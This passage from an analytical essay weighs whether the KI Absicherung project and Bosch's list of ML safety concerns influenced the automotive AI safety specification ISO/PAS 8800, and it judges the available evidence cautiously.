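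The specification also resembles KI Absicherung's wider method. Its annexes include an example assurance argument and a worked example of STPA, the hazard analysis method the project used. A section on quantitative targets and qualitative arguments covers a subject the partners had left for future research. If the project did influence the drafters, it is at least as likely to have done so through its work on safety arguments as through the list. But STPA and assurance arguments are much older than KI Absicherung, so these similarities do not prove influence either.

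### The claim that the list inspired the specification

Abrecht and colleagues make the most direct claim of influence, writing in their abstract that the concept of safety concerns has "already inspired" academic publications and upcoming standards such as ISO/PAS 8800. All four work at Bosch, where the list began. They may know of unpublished discussions, but they also have an interest in their concept's success.

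The rest of their paper is more cautious. In the discussion section, they hope to inform practitioners so that safety concerns "can be considered in upcoming standards", and they cite ISO/PAS 8800 as a project still in development. They do not name a clause that the list changed or a person who took it to the committee. Their claim is also about the concept of organising safety work around underlying causes, which could have encouraged the drafters to include a causal model even if they copied none of the list's entries.

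In June 2022, Fraunhofer IAIS announced that KI Absicherung's results would go to the ISO/PAS 8800 committee and to ASAM, an association that develops standards for the car industry. Work on ISO/PAS 8800 had started nine months earlier, so the results could have arrived in time to influence it. But the announcement described a plan, so it does not show what the partners submitted, whether that included the list, or what the committee did with it.

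The foreword and introduction of ISO/PAS 8800 mention neither KI Absicherung nor its safety concerns. Any citation would be in the clauses or bibliography of the full document, which ISO sells. A citation of the 2020 Bosch paper would show that the drafters knew the list, and its position in the text could show what they used the list for.

Shared membership is harder to establish from these documents. The foreword names the responsible committee and subcommittee but no individuals, and Fraunhofer IAIS lists only organisations. They therefore do not show whether someone like Simon Burton, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on logically sound safety arguments with Cheng and Schuster, took part in both efforts. Even a confirmed overlap would show only that ideas could have passed between the two. A researcher would need the working group's drafts and comments to trace the causal model or the section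 on alignment to a particular proposal.
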